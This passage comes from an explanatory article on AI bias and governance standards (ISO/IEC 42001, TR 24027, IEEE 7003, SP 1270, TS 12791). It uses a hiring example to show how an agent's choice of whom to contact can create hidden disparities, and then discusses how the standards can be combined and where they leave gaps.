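Agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, raise a different problem. Suppose a recruiting agent searches for candidates, writes to them and shortlists those who reply. There are 2,000 qualified people, 500 of whom have a career gap, and everyone the agent contacts replies:

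| | No career gap | Career gap |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people | 1,500 | 500 |
| Contacted by the agent | 900 | 100 |
| Shortlisted | 180 | 20 |
| Share of those contacted | 20% | 20% |
| Share of qualified people | 12% | 4% |

Qualified people without a gap were three times as likely to reach the shortlist as those with one, because the agent contacted far more of them. A test on only the people who replied would still show perfect demographic parity.

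To find out whether the agent ignored some candidates, the employer needs a record of everyone the agent considered. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control on event logs, and an organisation that adopts the control must keep logs at least while the system is in use. The guidance gives outputs outside the intended range as an example of what to log, but ignoring a candidate produces no unusual output. The employer would have to decide to log ignored candidates as well.

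TR 24027 warns that unintended harm becomes more likely as automation increases and human oversight weakens, and that using several AI applications for one task adds to the risk. But it doesn't explain how to measure bias across a chain of decisions, or how to test an agent that may take different steps each time.

### Using the documents together

The documents cover different parts of the work, so an organisation can combine them. ISO/IEC 42001 avoids detailed guidance on management processes and explicitly lets organisations use other standards and frameworks. An annex to TR 24027 suggests how to connect different levels, since a control at one level often becomes an objective at the level below. Smith places TR 24027 in a similar structure, where it supplies the terms, metrics and methods for bias, and separate standards cover data quality, testing and risk management.

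For the CV program, the combination could work like this:

1. Under ISO/IEC 42001, top management adopts the objective that suitable applicants should have a similar chance of an interview whether or not they have taken a career break. It makes a named manager responsible.
2. Before designing anything, the team uses SP 1270 to look for causes outside the data. It finds that the employer has usually promoted people with unbroken service.
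3. The team opens a bias profile under IEEE 7003, consults carers and sets a boundary.
4. It chooses a metric and possible treatments from TR 24027, and uses TS 12791 to fix testable acceptance criteria before it sees any results.
5. The results go into the bias profile and the next management review, where managers decide whether to keep the program.

If the employer writes these steps into its management system, it can no longer skip TR 24027's advice without breaking its own rules.

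TS 12791 also requires an organisation to declare which stakeholders took part in decisions about the system, and requires those stakeholders to indicate whether they are satisfied with how it operates. An outsider can therefore look for a definite answer. But the employer still chooses the stakeholders, and the clause does not give a dissatisfied carer a veto.

Combining the documents does not settle how large a difference to accept, and their different ideas of bias can cause confusion. The employer might classify the reward for unbroken service as wanted bias under IEEE 7003 because it reduces staff turnover, but under SP 1270 the same reward could be a systemic bias that the team should question. The employer needs to decide in advance who resolves such a conflict, preferably someone who doesn't benefit from lower turnover.

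Another gap is how to retire an AI system. NIST's crosswalk matches the decommissioning provision in its AI Risk Management Framework with ISO/IEC 42001's control on operation and monitoring. The guidance on that control covers monitoring, repairs, updates and support, but not when or how to retire a system. An employer that followed the crosswalk could therefore have a procedure for repairing the CV program but none for retiring it.
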